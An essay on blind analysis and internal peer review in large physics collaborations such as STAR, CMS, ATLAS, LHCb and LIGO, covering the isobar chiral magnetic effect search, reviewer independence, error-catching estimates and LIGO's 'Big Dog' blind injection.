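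The collaboration was looking for the chiral magnetic effect. When two heavy nuclei collide off-centre, their protons create a very strong magnetic field. Theory predicts that if the hot matter between the nuclei contains unequal numbers of left-handed and right-handed quarks, the field will drive positive and negative charges apart. Earlier experiments had detected charge separation, but ordinary processes cause most or all of it.

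To tell the two apart, STAR compared collisions of ruthenium nuclei with collisions of zirconium nuclei. Both nuclei have a total of 96 protons and neutrons, but ruthenium has 44 protons and zirconium has 40, so ruthenium collisions should have a stronger magnetic field and about the same background. If background made up 80% of the charge separation, the physicists expected the separation to be about 3% greater in ruthenium. A slight bias could change the result when the difference is that small, so they hid which nucleus each collision came from.

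The STAR Council accepted the procedure in January 2018, before the collider produced any of the data. It has three steps.

| Step | What analysts receive | What remains hidden | What they may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Files that mix events from both nuclei | The nucleus behind each event | Selections and code, until they commit the code to a repository |
| 2 | Files that each come from one half-hour run, under a false run number | The nucleus used in each run | Corrections for individual runs, and code that has to change as a direct result |
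| 3 | The complete data with all labels restored | Nothing | Only "mistakes", narrowly defined |

The collider switched often between the two nuclei, so that slow changes in the detector would affect both alike. Two experts knew how the events had been mixed, and neither could take part in the blind analyses. The same restriction applied to the calibration experts, the committee that chose which runs were good enough, and the roughly 5% of members who checked raw data during the run. The software team also removed about a tenth of the events at random, because otherwise an analyst might have used the event counters to work out which nucleus was in use.

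The collaboration had considered scrambling the data on individual particles but decided against it. If the software had randomised the particles' charges, analysts could not have corrected for the difference in how efficiently the detector records positive and negative particles.

Before the second step, analysts had to write detailed notes on their selections, corrections and systematic uncertainties, together with the criteria for any later corrections to individual runs. They updated these notes before the third step. Each time, they also gave their code to their physics working group and to a "godparent committee", which followed the analysis from an early stage. Once the committee was satisfied, the analysts presented their work to the conveners and the physics analysis coordinator. If analysts still disagreed about whether to unblind, STAR's management decided.

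The collaboration rehearsed the procedure on gold collisions from the same year. The analysts tuned their code on disguised data, then ran it on the undisguised data and got consistent results. This showed that the files were usable, but not that the assumptions behind the ruthenium and zirconium comparison were right.

After unblinding, reviewers had to verify that the frozen code had produced the results. Analysts could correct only "mistakes", which Adam and colleagues define as errors in arithmetic or unintended departures from the approved and documented procedure. They could fix a program that applied a different selection from the one in the notes, but they could not change their minds about the selection itself. If they corrected a mistake, they also had to publish the original result and explain the change. STAR also prohibited preliminary results and required each paper to state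 whether the analysis had followed the procedure.

### An assumption that failed

Five groups analysed the data independently. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Results from Search for 'Chiral Magnetic Effect' at RHIC* reports that the work took three years. Each method had its own definition of a positive result, and the collaboration required five sigma to claim the effect (Dunlop 2021, *STAR Isobar Blind Analysis Results*). *Search for the Chiral Effect Using Isobar Collisions and BES-II* lists as one main criterion that charge separation, adjusted for the collective flow of the particles, should be greater in ruthenium than in zirconium, giving a ruthenium-to-zirconium ratio above 1.

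The ratio was 0.966, with an uncertainty of 0.005. *Search for the Chiral Magnetic Effect with Isobar Collisions* (Abdallah, Aboona et al., 2021) therefore reported no signature that met the criteria. But the physicists would have expected a ratio close to 1 without the effect, so it was strange that the result was below 1 by almost seven times its uncertainty.

The labels, once restored, revealed the reason. Ruthenium collisions produced more particles than zirconium collisions that were equally off-centre. The background in the measured charge separation, $\Delta\gamma$, behaves roughly as

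$$\Delta\gamma_{\text{background}} \propto \frac{v_2}{N}$$

where $v_2$ is the strength of the flow and $N$ is the number of particles. The analysts had anticipated that the flow might differ between the nuclei, so they divided by it. They had not allowed for a difference in $N$, which made the background smaller in ruthenium and pulled the ratio below 1. *Chiral magnetic effect in heavy ion collisions and beyond* (2022) gives the same explanation.

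The assumption that failed was in the 2019 protocol. Adam and colleagues had written, citing simulations, that the difference in particle numbers would have a negligible effect on the background in the collisions STAR planned to use. Using five independent groups could expose a coding error in any one of them, but all five judged their results by criteria that depended on this assumption. The blinding also prevented the analysts from comparing the two nuclei and noticing the problem. The recused experts, who knew which nucleus was which, could presumably have compared the particle numbers without revealing anything about charge separation, and a future protocol might well include such a check.

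The failed assumption was not a "mistake" under STAR's definition, because the arithmetic was correct and the analysts had followed the approved procedure. So they published the result their criteria gave and reported that they had found the difference in particle numbers after unblinding.

*Estimate of a nonflow baseline for the chiral magnetic effect* (2022) notes that if physicists also multiply by the number of particles, the simplest expectation for background alone is again 1, and the STAR results lie above it. The same data can look like a clear failure or a possible hint, depending on whether physicists apply a factor they introduced after seeing the results. The factor has a good physical justification, but a ratio above 1 is not yet evidence of the effect, because other background differences can raise it too. STAR continued to work on these backgrounds, and its next major paper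 on the question, *Upper Limit on the Chiral Magnetic Effect in Isobar Collisions* (Abdulhamid, Aboona and colleagues, 2023), reported an upper limit on the effect, not a detection.

### Does physics need blinding?

Golub thinks blinding has little place in physics. He takes most of his material from a 2005 review by Klein and Roodman, who support blinding but concede they cannot say conclusively whether bias has influenced past measurements. Their historical plots show several measured values staying close to earlier averages and then jumping. Golub replies that the jumps coincide with large improvements in accuracy, which suggests that physicists had switched to better techniques.

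That is a fair criticism of the plots, though new techniques don't explain why the earlier values agreed so well with each other. Golub also doesn't discuss the B meson lifetimes. The evidence for bias is still circumstantial, and the case for blinding depends partly on how little extra work it requires.

Golub argues that blind analysis has serious drawbacks, because analysts who can't see the answer may miss systematic errors and unexpected events. The KTeV experiment, for example, had to remove its secret sign early to evaluate its systematic uncertainties fully. This shows that analysts can hide too much. However, KTeV kept its secret constant, so its analysts still couldn't see the value itself.

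Another of Golub's examples is less convincing. The physicist B. Richter recalled that he had concentrated on reducing background in a search for a rare pion decay, because an earlier experiment had set a very low limit on the decay. When he heard that a group at CERN had seen it at a much higher rate, he changed a setting and found the signal immediately. Golub presents this as a case where blinding got in the way. But in Richter's account the earlier limit misled him, so the story is at least as good an example of the bias that blinding is meant to prevent.

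Someone with excellent character can still stop looking for bugs too soon, and the physicist in Barlow's description does so without cheating. Golub, however, ends by recalling a mentor who said that experimental physics was all about "Character".

Chekanov makes the more practical objection that blinding works best when analysts can predict the background accurately without looking at the signal region, which they can't do in many LHC searches. In searches for new particles that decay into two jets, theory predicts the background to within a few per cent, while the data are precise to a few tenths of a per cent or better. Analysts therefore have to fit a smooth curve to the data and look for a bump. Chekanov would let them look directly at the signal region, provided that they use standard selections from specialist groups and check any bump thoroughly. This seems sensible for simple searches,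 since analysts who can't adjust the selection have fewer ways to produce the answer they want.

Chekanov also notes that physicists found the W boson, the gluon and the top quark without strict blinding, and that blind searches have made no unexpected discoveries beyond the Standard Model in recent decades. The lack of such discoveries is weak evidence against blinding, because there may have been nothing within reach to find. It is also difficult, as he acknowledges, to count the false discoveries that blinding has prevented.

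### What may change afterwards

Junk and Lyons describe the strictest rule, under which the collaboration agrees before unblinding to accept whatever result it gets, and an analysis is not fully blind if any step changes afterwards. Lyons also gives a looser, unwritten rule that analysts should change nothing "unless people would regard you as stupid not to do so". His example is a dark matter search in which every candidate event appears at midnight between the first Saturday and Sunday of the month. No sensible physicist would publish that as a discovery just because the protocol had not anticipated the pattern.

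Klein and Roodman similarly see no reason to publish an analysis known to be wrong just because the analysts did it blind. Golub responds with a case from Klein and Roodman's review. A group in Irvine measured the force of gravity while an outsider kept the exact mass of one component secret. After learning the mass, the group improved its analysis but still published the earlier result. Golub takes this to mean that the group published a result it knew to be wrong. But an analysis that can be improved is not necessarily wrong, and the group later published the improvements too, so readers could see how much they changed the answer.

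Chekanov doubts that collaborations can follow the strict rule when a result surprises them. A collaboration that sees an unexpected signal will check it extensively before publishing, and some of those checks may lead to changes. He calls such an analysis "semi-blinded" and reserves the strictest category for cases like the Higgs boson, where physicists knew what signal to expect and had two experiments to compare.

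But further checks need not undermine a blind result. Analysts can test an excess in many ways and report what they find without changing the original number. The problem arises when they replace that number and readers see only the new one. STAR's rule of publishing both numbers solves this problem even when the correction is plainly right, and it would work equally well for Lyons's midnight events. Chekanov asks only that analysts agree on the type of blinding before they start and describe it in the paper, since published articles often don't explain how strictly the authors followed it.

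## How separate are the reviewers from the analysts?

Blinding protects a result only if the people who decide when analysts may look at the result can judge the method fairly. That depends partly on how separate these reviewers are from the analysts. Separation of persons means that the reviewers did not do the work they are judging, and separation of appointment means that the analysts did not pick them. Separation of information depends on what reviewers see and on whether they can learn about the analysis from anyone except the analysts. Separation of interest means that reviewers gain nothing when the collaboration publishes the result. Collaborations mostly achieve the first two. They do much less to separate information, and because reviewers and analysts share authorship, their interests cannot be completely separate.

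### People who did not do the work

Under its written publication procedure, LHCb (2011) assigns each analysis two reviewers who must not be "directly involved" in it. Because this rule excludes only direct involvement, a reviewer may still belong to the same working group as the analysts or have written software they rely on.

Junk and Lyons describe a similar rule at CDF, an experiment at Fermilab's former proton-antiproton collider. Its review committees consisted of members who had worked on similar topics but not on the result in question. It is hard to see an alternative, because the physicists best able to find a flaw in a search for a rare decay have usually worked on related searches, often with the same colleagues and tools.

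Reviewers can also become less independent during the review. CDF's committees often joined while the authors were still drafting, and met them regularly to improve the analysis. A reviewer who has suggested a better background estimate can't easily judge it as an outsider would. At CDF, the working group on the subject had to approve every change to the analysis, which was a safeguard against this problem. At CMS, the ARC takes over from the conveners after pre-approval, and other members may not get a formal chance to question the changes made by the ARC and the analysts until the approval talk.

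The LIGO Scientific Collaboration searches for gravitational waves, but it reviews its papers in much the same way as particle physics collaborations do and has published far more of its rules. Its policies assign one team to check the code and results and another to read the paper as a journal referee would (LIGO Scientific Collaboration, 2023). The people who have spent months on the code are therefore not the only ones who decide whether the text claims too much. LIGO labelled this part of its policies a draft, although it had copied the text almost word for word from its internal wiki.

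### Who picks the reviewers

At CMS, the Physics Coordinator and the chair of the Publications Committee jointly appoint the ARC. Neither leads the working group that produced the analysis, and because they must agree, neither can alone fill the ARC with people who favor or oppose a result. But the Physics Coordinator also weighs the objections at the approval talk, so the ARC gives its opinion in front of someone who helped choose its members.

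At ATLAS, the chair of the Publication Committee appoints each Editorial Board. The University of Liverpool's *Elected ATLAS Publication committee chair* reports that the chair is elected at a collaboration meeting and serves for two years, the first as deputy. *New position* (2023), from the Barcelona physics institute IFAE, describes the same arrangement for an earlier chair. A chair who serves so briefly and wasn't chosen by any one working group has little reason to favour one. The chair is more likely to be unaware of personal ties between analysts and possible reviewers, because ATLAS has regularly published more than 100 journal articles a year and nobody can know the ties for all of them.

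The published rules give analysts and their groups different amounts of influence.

| Reviewers | Who appoints them | Role of the analysts or their group |
|---|---|---|
| CMS, ARC | Physics Coordinator and Publications Committee chair | None described; senior members often suggest names |
| ATLAS, Editorial Board | Publication Committee chair | A convener requests the board |
| LHCb, two reviewers (2011) | Physics Coordinator, after consulting the spokesperson | The convener advises on whether to go towards publication |
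| LIGO, code and results (2023) | Review chairs | The analysis group can suggest members |
| LIGO, papers signed by a few members (2023) | Editorial Board | Authors are free to suggest reviewers, and LIGO encourages it |

LIGO is unusually frank about the last of these. It tells authors that they are more likely to get a prompt review if they arrange in advance for a qualified expert to do it. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *New LSC Review Procedures* (2007) already had authors of technical papers suggest reviewers. Arranging a reviewer in advance saves time, but a reviewer who has agreed to help the authors starts out friendly to them. For results that the whole collaboration signs, the analysis group can only suggest members of the review team, but its chairs, who are roughly equivalent to conveners, give the final sign-off on the check of the code and results. LIGO's management then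 approves the paper only after the reviewers confirm that they have validated every result.

ALICE also has a standing Editorial Board that oversees all its publications, and it lists the board's members on its public website. Because the board is permanent, nobody can select it to suit one paper. But ALICE makes the board responsible for both the quality of papers and their prompt publication, and the spokesperson and physics coordinator are automatically members. Members of such a board may care less about any single result than about keeping the whole programme on schedule.

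Published rules on conflicts of interest are sparse. Apart from the ban on direct involvement, nothing in LHCb's 2011 procedure stops the Physics Coordinator from choosing a reviewer from the analysts' own university, or a former supervisor of one of them. LIGO's conflict-of-interest rules concern members who also belong to other experiments. Members may not belong to a competing collaboration, and must disclose membership of any other relevant collaboration in a database that all of LIGO can see. These rules guard against divided loyalty to LIGO rather than excessive loyalty to a colleague. The public descriptions of review at CMS and ATLAS mention no conflict rule for reviewers.

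A strict rule against ties between reviewers and analysts might be unworkable, because most qualified reviewers in a specialised field have probably shared a supervisor, an employer or a project with one of the analysts. Disclosure would be easier. LIGO already runs a database for outside memberships, and recording ties between reviewers and analysts in the same way would take little work.

Reviewers also need some protection when they disagree with the analysts. At LHCb, the analysts can't overrule their reviewers. They must either make the changes that members request or explain to the reviewers' satisfaction why they haven't. If the two sides can't agree, the Editorial Board decides in consultation with the Physics Coordinator and the spokesperson, so senior managers can still overrule the reviewers.

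### What reviewers see

Blinding keeps reviewers from favouring a method because of the result it gives, but they still depend on the analysts, who write the analysis note, give the talks and answer the questions. Under LHCb's procedure, reviewers study the supporting documents and discuss them with the analysts, so they mostly see what the analysts thought worth writing down.

LIGO expects more of its reviewers, who must trace every plot and table to its source, rerun the code that produced it and check that the code works as claimed. Each reviewer must sign off explicitly. These checks catch a figure made with an old version of the code, or a selection that differs from the one in the text. They are less likely to expose an assumption that the reviewers share with the analysts, because the reviewers are still following the analysts' steps.

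Reviewers usually have access to the data. Junk and Lyons note that a large experiment shares its reconstructed data with all its members, so in principle a sceptical reviewer could write a separate program and repeat the central measurement. The public procedures of CMS, ATLAS and LHCb don't include this step, and few reviewers would volunteer for it because they have their own research to do.

Access to unfinished drafts varies more. Araque Espinosa and colleagues report that ATLAS limits its repositories to the people involved, so most other members presumably see a paper only when it circulates. LIGO wants drafting to be open to the whole collaboration, and asks anyone who privately requests a substantial change to enter it in a shared list of issues. Its policy calls for "No back-door channels for certain collaboration members", which suggests that senior people had been using such channels,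 or that somebody feared they would.

### Named reviewers

Journal referees are normally anonymous, but internal reviewers are not. LHCb lists them next to the analysts on the analysis web page. For short-author papers, LIGO's Editorial Board tells the authors who their reviewers are.

A named reviewer can ask the analysts for an extra plot and discuss it with them the same afternoon, which is much faster than exchanging letters through a journal editor. Colleagues can also see which reviewers were careless. But a young physicist on a temporary contract may hesitate to press a senior analyst who could later be on a hiring committee, and internal review largely gives up the anonymity that protects people in that position. It is unknown how often reviewers hold back for this reason, and they would have little incentive to admit it.

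As a small remedy, members of LIGO's Editorial Board grade their comments as "suggest", "recommend", "urge" or "insist", and must discuss a comment among themselves before using either of the two strongest words. The authors then know which comments they can decline. Serious objections also come from several people, so the authors can't easily dismiss them as one reviewer's pet concern.

Reviews by whole institutes offer something similar. Junk and Lyons report that each institution in the LHC collaborations must read and comment on a quota of papers. At LHCb, the chair of the Editorial Board picks the institutes for each draft in consultation with the spokesperson. In one circulation notice, LHCb asked for comments from groups in Lausanne, Zurich, Heidelberg, Amsterdam, Frascati and Manchester, and made the contact authors responsible for answering every comment. The CMS group at CERN signs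 its reviews "Your colleagues in the CERN group", so a student who spots a problem can raise it without giving their name.

These readers are usually further from the work than an ARC, and the analysts don't select them. They also know much less about it. LHCb normally gives members two weeks to comment on a draft, which is enough time to notice that a claim doesn't follow from a plot but hardly enough to work through the code behind the plot.

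### Committees that serve many analyses

A statistics committee advises analysts across the whole collaboration. Junk and Lyons recommend at least six members, and preferably more, because the questions are intricate and the experts sometimes disagree. Its members have less at stake in any one result than the people who work on that subject. They can also notice when two teams treat the same kind of uncertainty differently, which an ARC that reads only one analysis can't.

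The committee's separation depends on when it gets involved, though. Junk and Lyons want analysts to consult it at the start, so that they don't spend months on a method that reviewers later reject. This is good advice, but committee members who helped choose a method are no longer outsiders when somebody questions it. The CMS committee's mandate was also largely advisory shortly before the LHC began taking data. Its members made formal recommendations when a physics group or the Physics Coordinator requested them. They also advised anyone who asked, but an analyst who was confident and wrong might never have consulted them.

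Rival collaborations such as ATLAS and CMS don't pool their statisticians, though this would give each of them advice from people with no share in the paper. Junk and Lyons give two reasons. Unfinished results are confidential, and members may not trust a competitor's advice. A rival gains if the other experiment overstates its uncertainties, because that experiment's result then looks less reliable. Junk and Lyons say that even the fear of such bias is enough to prevent joint committees. An outsider can therefore also have a stake in the result, and a colleague who shares the credit may sometimes give more honest advice than a competitor. Junk and Lyons add that independent committees on methods have been very useful in clinical trials.

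Under its 2007 procedures, LIGO sought outside comments on each observational paper before submitting it to a journal. It posted the paper publicly and gave other gravitational-wave groups two weeks to respond. The collaboration had already approved the result by then, so confidentiality no longer mattered.

### Parallel analyses and what they share

Two teams that do the same analysis separately can check each other more thoroughly than a reviewer can check either. STAR, for example, used five groups for its blind search. The philosopher of science Staley (2004), in *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims*, explains the value of agreement between separate tests by distinguishing the strength of evidence from the security of the claim that it is evidence. Any test relies on assumptions about its own reliability, and these may be false. If a second test gives the same answer without needing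 the same assumptions, the claim becomes more secure.

Parallel teams in one collaboration share many of their assumptions, however. Suppose that two teams measure the same quantity. Each has an uncertainty of 3 units from its own choices, which are independent of the other team's, and 4 units from a calibration that both teams use. Combining these in the usual way gives each team a total uncertainty of 5. If the teams average their answers, the uncertainty falls only to

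$$\sqrt{\frac{3^2}{2}+4^2}\approx 4.5$$

and even a hundred teams could not get it below 4. Comparing the answers doesn't help with the calibration either. An error in it shifts both answers by the same amount, so the teams would typically differ by about 4.2 units whether the calibration was perfect or badly wrong. Their agreement is evidence about their own choices only. In practice, they would also be using many of the same collisions, and particle physicists don't call two analyses independent when the data overlap.

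Collaborations share calibrations, which helps guard against bias. Junk and Lyons point out that a team calibrating its own detector signals might unconsciously adjust them towards the result it hoped for. A specialist group has to supply the same calibration to everyone, so it has less opportunity to adjust it to suit one set of analysts.

The shared tools do get their own reviews. Calibration results need approval in much the same way as physics results. LHCb reviews papers on the performance of its detector and software once within the responsible project or working group and once outside it, then circulates them to the whole collaboration (LHCb, 2025).

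Other things that analysts and reviewers share get less scrutiny. They use the same simulation and software releases, and they learned the same recipes when they joined. In *How Superorganisms Change*, the sociologist Knorr-Cetina compares a particle physics experiment to a "superorganism" and argues that physicists settle much of their consensus at the beginning, when they fix the technology and select the groups that will take part. If she is right, then before any analysis exists, reviewers and analysts already agree on what the detector can measure, and an ARC deals mainly with the questions that this agreement leaves open.

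Collaborations also have a reason to avoid parallel analyses, because a second team on the same subject could be working on a different one. When the CMS three-boson team merged with the Northwestern group, the analysis probably improved, but the people best placed to repeat it independently were now part of it.

Separate experiments share less. According to *Designing for Reproducibility* (2019), a study of research practices at CERN, the LHC collaborations work mostly independently so that they can verify one another's findings. When two collaborations combine their data, members of each often do so with their own methods and compare the answers. Junk and Lyons say that this can expose mistakes in the files the collaborations exchange. But they warn that results can share sources of systematic error even when the data, detectors and collaborations are all different.

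### Sharing the credit and the blame

Reviewers are co-authors of the papers they review. One view is that this makes them strict, because they will share the embarrassment if the result is wrong. CMS suggests this may explain its heated pre-approval meetings, where members expect any paper they sign to be "watertight". Another view is that co-authorship makes them lenient, because they will share the credit if the result succeeds.

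A reviewer gains almost no credit from one more ordinary paper, because an ATLAS author signs more than a hundred a year, most of them about other people's work. *Report from the IUPAP Commission on Particles and Fields (C11)* (2008) concluded that publication lists no longer work as the main way to assess individual particle physicists.

Reviewers and analysts sign the same paper, but the reviewers' interest in it is usually weak, and the analysts have much more to gain. LHCb lets members use results in student theses, job applications and funding applications before it has approved them, if the work is mostly their own and uncontroversial. These exceptions suggest that an analysis matters to the careers of the people doing it.

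When a discovery seems possible, competition encourages collaborations to publish quickly, and everyone in the collaboration that publishes first can say they took part. They can be rewarded before anyone knows whether the result is right. Physicists involved in the experiments that reported the Θ⁺, a five-quark particle that turned out not to exist, received national prizes. One protection is that experimentalists almost never test theories they invented themselves, so they may want a discovery without caring much which theory it supports.

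Nearly 400 physicists were going to sign CDF's paper on its search for the top quark, and they disagreed about what they had found. Staley's book *The Evidence for the Top Quark* reconstructs the search from oral histories and internal documents. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the optimists wanted to call the paper "Discovery of the Top Quark" and the sceptics "Search for the Top Quark". They compromised on "Evidence for the Top Quark", and claimed to have observed the particle only after another run of the collider.

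Shared credit didn't make everyone at CDF lenient. LIGO's members also argued, sometimes heatedly, over whether an apparent gravitational wave nicknamed "Big Dog" was real and what to say about it publicly. According to Science News, the sociologist Harry Collins had almost unrestricted access to the collaboration's internal discussions as he followed those debates.

But both cases were potential discoveries that hundreds of colleagues were watching. Fear of embarrassment is probably strongest for results like these, and much weaker for a routine limit on a particle that few people expected to exist. If that limit is slightly wrong, perhaps nobody will notice, and any blame would be spread over thousands of authors. The more likely problem with such a limit is that reviewers don't care enough whether it's right.

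Staley also found that some proposed methods made no progress at CDF because their proponents lacked the influence to get colleagues to investigate them. Staley doesn't conclude that social influence determined the result, except in a very limited sense. Still, rules about how reviewers are appointed can't remove this dependence on influence, because reviewers have limited time and are more likely to follow up a doubt when it comes from somebody they already take seriously.

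## How often does internal review catch errors?

ATLAS, CMS, LHCb and CDF do not appear to have published how many errors their reviewers found, or what share of all errors they caught. The public evidence consists of a few physicists' accounts, some indirect measures, and tests in which people planted something false to see whether anyone would notice.

### Why there is no count

Reviewers' comments and analysis notes are confidential. In September 2020, ATLAS (2020) said it was "currently not in favour" of making its internal notes public. Eight days later, De Almeida Dias and Vincter (2020), in *Some feedback from ATLAS*, said the same about releasing statistics based on such notes. They were answering a question about how to credit the people who write the notes, so this was not a refusal to publish error counts, but it suggests that ATLAS would be reluctant to do so.

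A collaboration could use its own records to count errors, since some, like CMS, keep the comments on each draft. Someone would have to decide which comments concern real errors. Non-specialists who read the CMS three-boson paper exposed a misleading interpretation, and it isn't obvious whether that should count as the same kind of error as a missing calibration factor.

Even a careful count of the errors reviewers catch would not give a catch rate, because nobody knows how many they miss. Catching 15 errors is very good if the analysis contained 16 and bad if it contained 60. A high count may also just mean that the analysts were careless.

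### What insiders describe

In *Publishing in Large Collaborations*, Conway, a physicist on CDF, describes the review of a search for the Higgs bosons that supersymmetry predicts. The team had a preliminary result in late 2007 and a draft paper some time after June 2008. CDF then assigned internal reviewers, whom it called "godparents". Some of their questions took weeks to answer because they required more analysis, and some of the answers led to further questions.

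During this review, the team found a minor software bug, repeated the whole final stage of the analysis, and found that the bug had very little effect on the result. CDF still required a second approval, with one presentation to the physics group (a "pre-blessing") and another two weeks later (the "blessing"). Conway dates this to March 2008, but the year was probably 2009, because the draft did not exist until after June 2008.

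Conway calls this a re-approval, so CDF must have approved the analysis before. If the bug was there from the start, an earlier stage of review missed it and a later one brought it to light. Conway doesn't say whether a godparent spotted the bug or the analysts found it while answering a question. A reviewer who finds no bugs may still help by making analysts reopen old code. Conway adds that the analysis software now has no known bugs, but that unknown ones remain.

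This is good evidence that review can catch a bug, but it's a single case. Physicists may also be more willing to tell such a story publicly when the bug turned out to be harmless than when reviewers saved them from a false discovery.

Junk and Lyons write that CDF working groups "frequently point out flaws in logic, data handling, analysis, documentation and presentation". The later reading by the whole collaboration may uncover more, and Junk and Lyons say the process often turns up even tiny flaws.

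If a late stage of review still finds flaws, the earlier stages missed them, and some probably remain after the last stage too. Finding tiny flaws this late is encouraging, because a reader who notices those would hopefully notice a large one, although some large errors don't show in the text. "Frequently" could mean once in every three analyses or ten times in each.

Sometimes a collaboration knows that its analyses contain an error but can't find the cause before publishing more results. *Conceptualization, implementation, and commissioning of real-time analysis in the High Level Trigger* (2018) reports that its author, who had the task of tracking down a bug that affected several LHCb analyses, "miserably failed" to do so before LHCb had published several more papers that later needed correction.

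### Errata, retractions and revised results

Nobody seems to have published a rate of errata (published corrections) for LHC papers, and a simple count would be hard to interpret because it would give every erratum the same weight and count some problems more than once. Aaboud, Aad and colleagues (2021), in *Erratum*, corrected an ATLAS paper in which a printed formula contained an extra factor of ½. The analysis code had the right formula, so the results did not change. Wu, Sapronov and colleagues (2025), in *Erratum*, only added some missing authors to another ATLAS paper. The LHCb errata corrected biased measurements, and several of these errata stemmed from one underlying problem.

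Errata also depend on someone rechecking the paper after publication. Outsiders can't rerun a recent LHC analysis, and the analysts have usually moved on to the next one, so a low erratum rate could mean either that the papers are sound or that few people checked them again.

Retractions are even less informative because they are so rare. Retraction Watch's *Elsevier retracts the least and reinstates the most new analysis finds* (2026) gives rates of 3.97 retractions per 10,000 articles for Elsevier and 9.06 for Springer Nature. At those rates, a thousand papers, about as many as CMS had submitted by mid-2020, would produce between 0.4 and 0.9 retractions. A collaboration with no retractions would therefore look much like any other group with the same number of papers.

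The retraction rates also reflect how publishers behave. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026), a preprint that examines 46,087 retractions, reports that publishers differ in how they detect problems and how long they take to act, with median delays from weeks to years. Hindawi's rate is about 80 times Elsevier's, largely because Wiley, Hindawi's new owner, retracted more than 11,000 papers in little over a year.

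Comparing preliminary results with final ones looks more promising, since much of the review happens in between, but a result can change even if review found no error. Junk and Lyons explain that analysts working to a deadline sometimes release a preliminary result before they have identified every source of systematic uncertainty, so they deliberately overestimate the uncertainty and expect to reduce it later. In Conway's case, the team found and fixed a real error but the result barely changed, so someone comparing the two versions would have concluded that review had found nothing.

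Results can also disappear with new data when reviewers have missed nothing, because a correct analysis can still produce a three-sigma fluctuation. In 2015, ATLAS and CMS both saw hints of a particle about 800 times as heavy as a proton. The hints never reached five sigma, and they disappeared with more data. Fowlie (2021), in *Comment on "Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results"*, notes that they had inspired about 500 publications by then. Fowlie thinks particle physicists have false discoveries under control but calls this sort of wasted effort "rampant". That is a reasonable complaint about how physicists react to weak evidence, but it doesn't show that reviewers missed an error.

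The fairest comparison would use only papers whose data stayed the same between the preliminary and final versions, as Conway's did, and would include the analysts' explanations of why each number changed. Only the collaborations could make this comparison.

Repeated measurements give some idea of how many errors survive all the checks. Junk and Lyons cite 2017 work by Bailey on how much the measured values of particle properties changed when physicists measured them again. Many of the measurements agree within their uncertainties, but there is a long tail of large disagreements, so serious errors have been published more often than the stated uncertainties suggest. It is hard to say how much of this reflects on internal review, because a wrong value may come from an experiment with few authors and little formal review.

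Journal referees provide another check after internal review. Conway's paper had already been through the godparents, the second approval and the whole collaboration, but the referees still asked questions and the authors made more changes. Conway doesn't mention that any of these changes corrected an error.

There is at least a rough figure for the errors that remain after ordinary peer review. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a language model to check 2,500 published AI papers, and the model flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of them. Most were minor, but between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on where they appeared, had at least one potentially substantive mistake. Somebody could run the same check on LHC papers fairly cheaply. A lower figure would be mildly encouraging, but it might only mean that having three thousand co-authors improves proofreading.

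### Comparing two reviewers' lists

A collaboration could estimate what share of errors its review catches, without knowing the total number, by having two reviewers examine the same analysis separately and counting the errors that both find. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking the fish from one catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second.

Suppose reviewer A finds 12 errors, reviewer B finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. B found 6 of A's 12, or half. If B finds half of all errors, then B's 10 must be half of the total, which gives

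$$N \approx \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, about 80% of the estimated 20, so about 4 remain.

The estimate assumes that an error A found is no easier for B to find than any other error. In practice, some errors are obvious and others are nearly invisible, so the reviewers' lists overlap more than this assumption predicts and the estimate comes out too low. Suppose the analysis also contained 10 errors in a shared calibration that neither reviewer would question. Their lists would not change and the estimate would still be 20, but the true total would be 30 and the real catch rate about 53%. The method can't detect shared errors like these, which are the most important to find.

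The bias can also go the other way. If A reads only the code and B reads only the paper, they will find few of the same errors, and the formula will give a total that is far too high. The estimate is also unstable when the counts are small. With 5 shared errors instead of 6, the estimated number of remaining errors rises from 4 to 7, and with 7 it falls to about 2.

Despite these faults, the method takes little effort, and collaborations already collect some of what it needs. LHCb and ALICE ask several institutes to comment on the same draft, and somebody could compare their lists. But these comments mostly concern the paper, not the analysis behind it. Learning about errors in the analysis would require the members of an ARC to write down their findings separately before discussing them. Somebody would also have to check which of the supposed errors were real, because two reviewers can share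 a misunderstanding.

### LIGO's planted signals

Planting a known fake avoids the problem of not knowing how many errors there were to find. LIGO has done this with secretly planted signals called blind injections. One of them was "Big Dog", an apparent gravitational wave that its members argued over.

According to LIGO, its analysts and those of the Virgo detector in Italy agreed in advance that a few chosen members could secretly add one or more signals to the data, or none. The details went into an envelope that the collaborations would open only after finishing their searches.

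The signal appeared on 16 September 2010 and looked like two very dense objects spiralling into each other. The analysts first had to work out how often noise in the two LIGO detectors would produce something similar by chance. As Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2011) describe in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*, they shifted one detector's data in time relative to the other's, so that no real wave could line up in both, and counted the coincidences that remained. With 100 shifts, they could say only that such an event would happen less than once in 23 years. They then used every possible multiple of a five-second shift on four months of data, equivalent to about 200,000 years of observation, and found five coincidences at least as strong, or one in 40,000 years. After they allowed for the six categories of event they had searched, the rate became one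 in 7,000 years.

The collaborations wrote a paper claiming evidence for a direct detection, without knowing that the signal was fake. A separate Detection Committee checked the work, and the members voted unanimously that it was good enough to announce. They learned that the signal was fake on 14 March 2011, when they opened the envelope containing that information.

LIGO considered this a great success, which it was for the search. It was a weaker test of the reviewers, because the signal really was in the data and a committee that approved everything would have passed. Testing whether reviewers can reject a bad result would require giving them a bad result to review.

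The exercise accidentally contained two errors, because the team that planted the signal had used old software with an outdated model of the wave and a wrong sign in one detector. The analysts therefore thought the signal probably came from two black holes in the direction of the constellation Canis Major, when the team had meant to imitate a neutron star and a black hole somewhere else. Nobody noticed the errors during six months of scrutiny, though the reviewers could hardly have inspected software that had to stay secret. Once they had the right answer to compare with, they found the cause within hours.

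The exercise also improved the analysts' software. In *Big Dig* (2013), the co-chair of the review of LIGO's codes for estimating masses, spins and positions writes that the exercise was the codes' first test in realistic conditions, and that an "often-torturous" validation was still going on years later.

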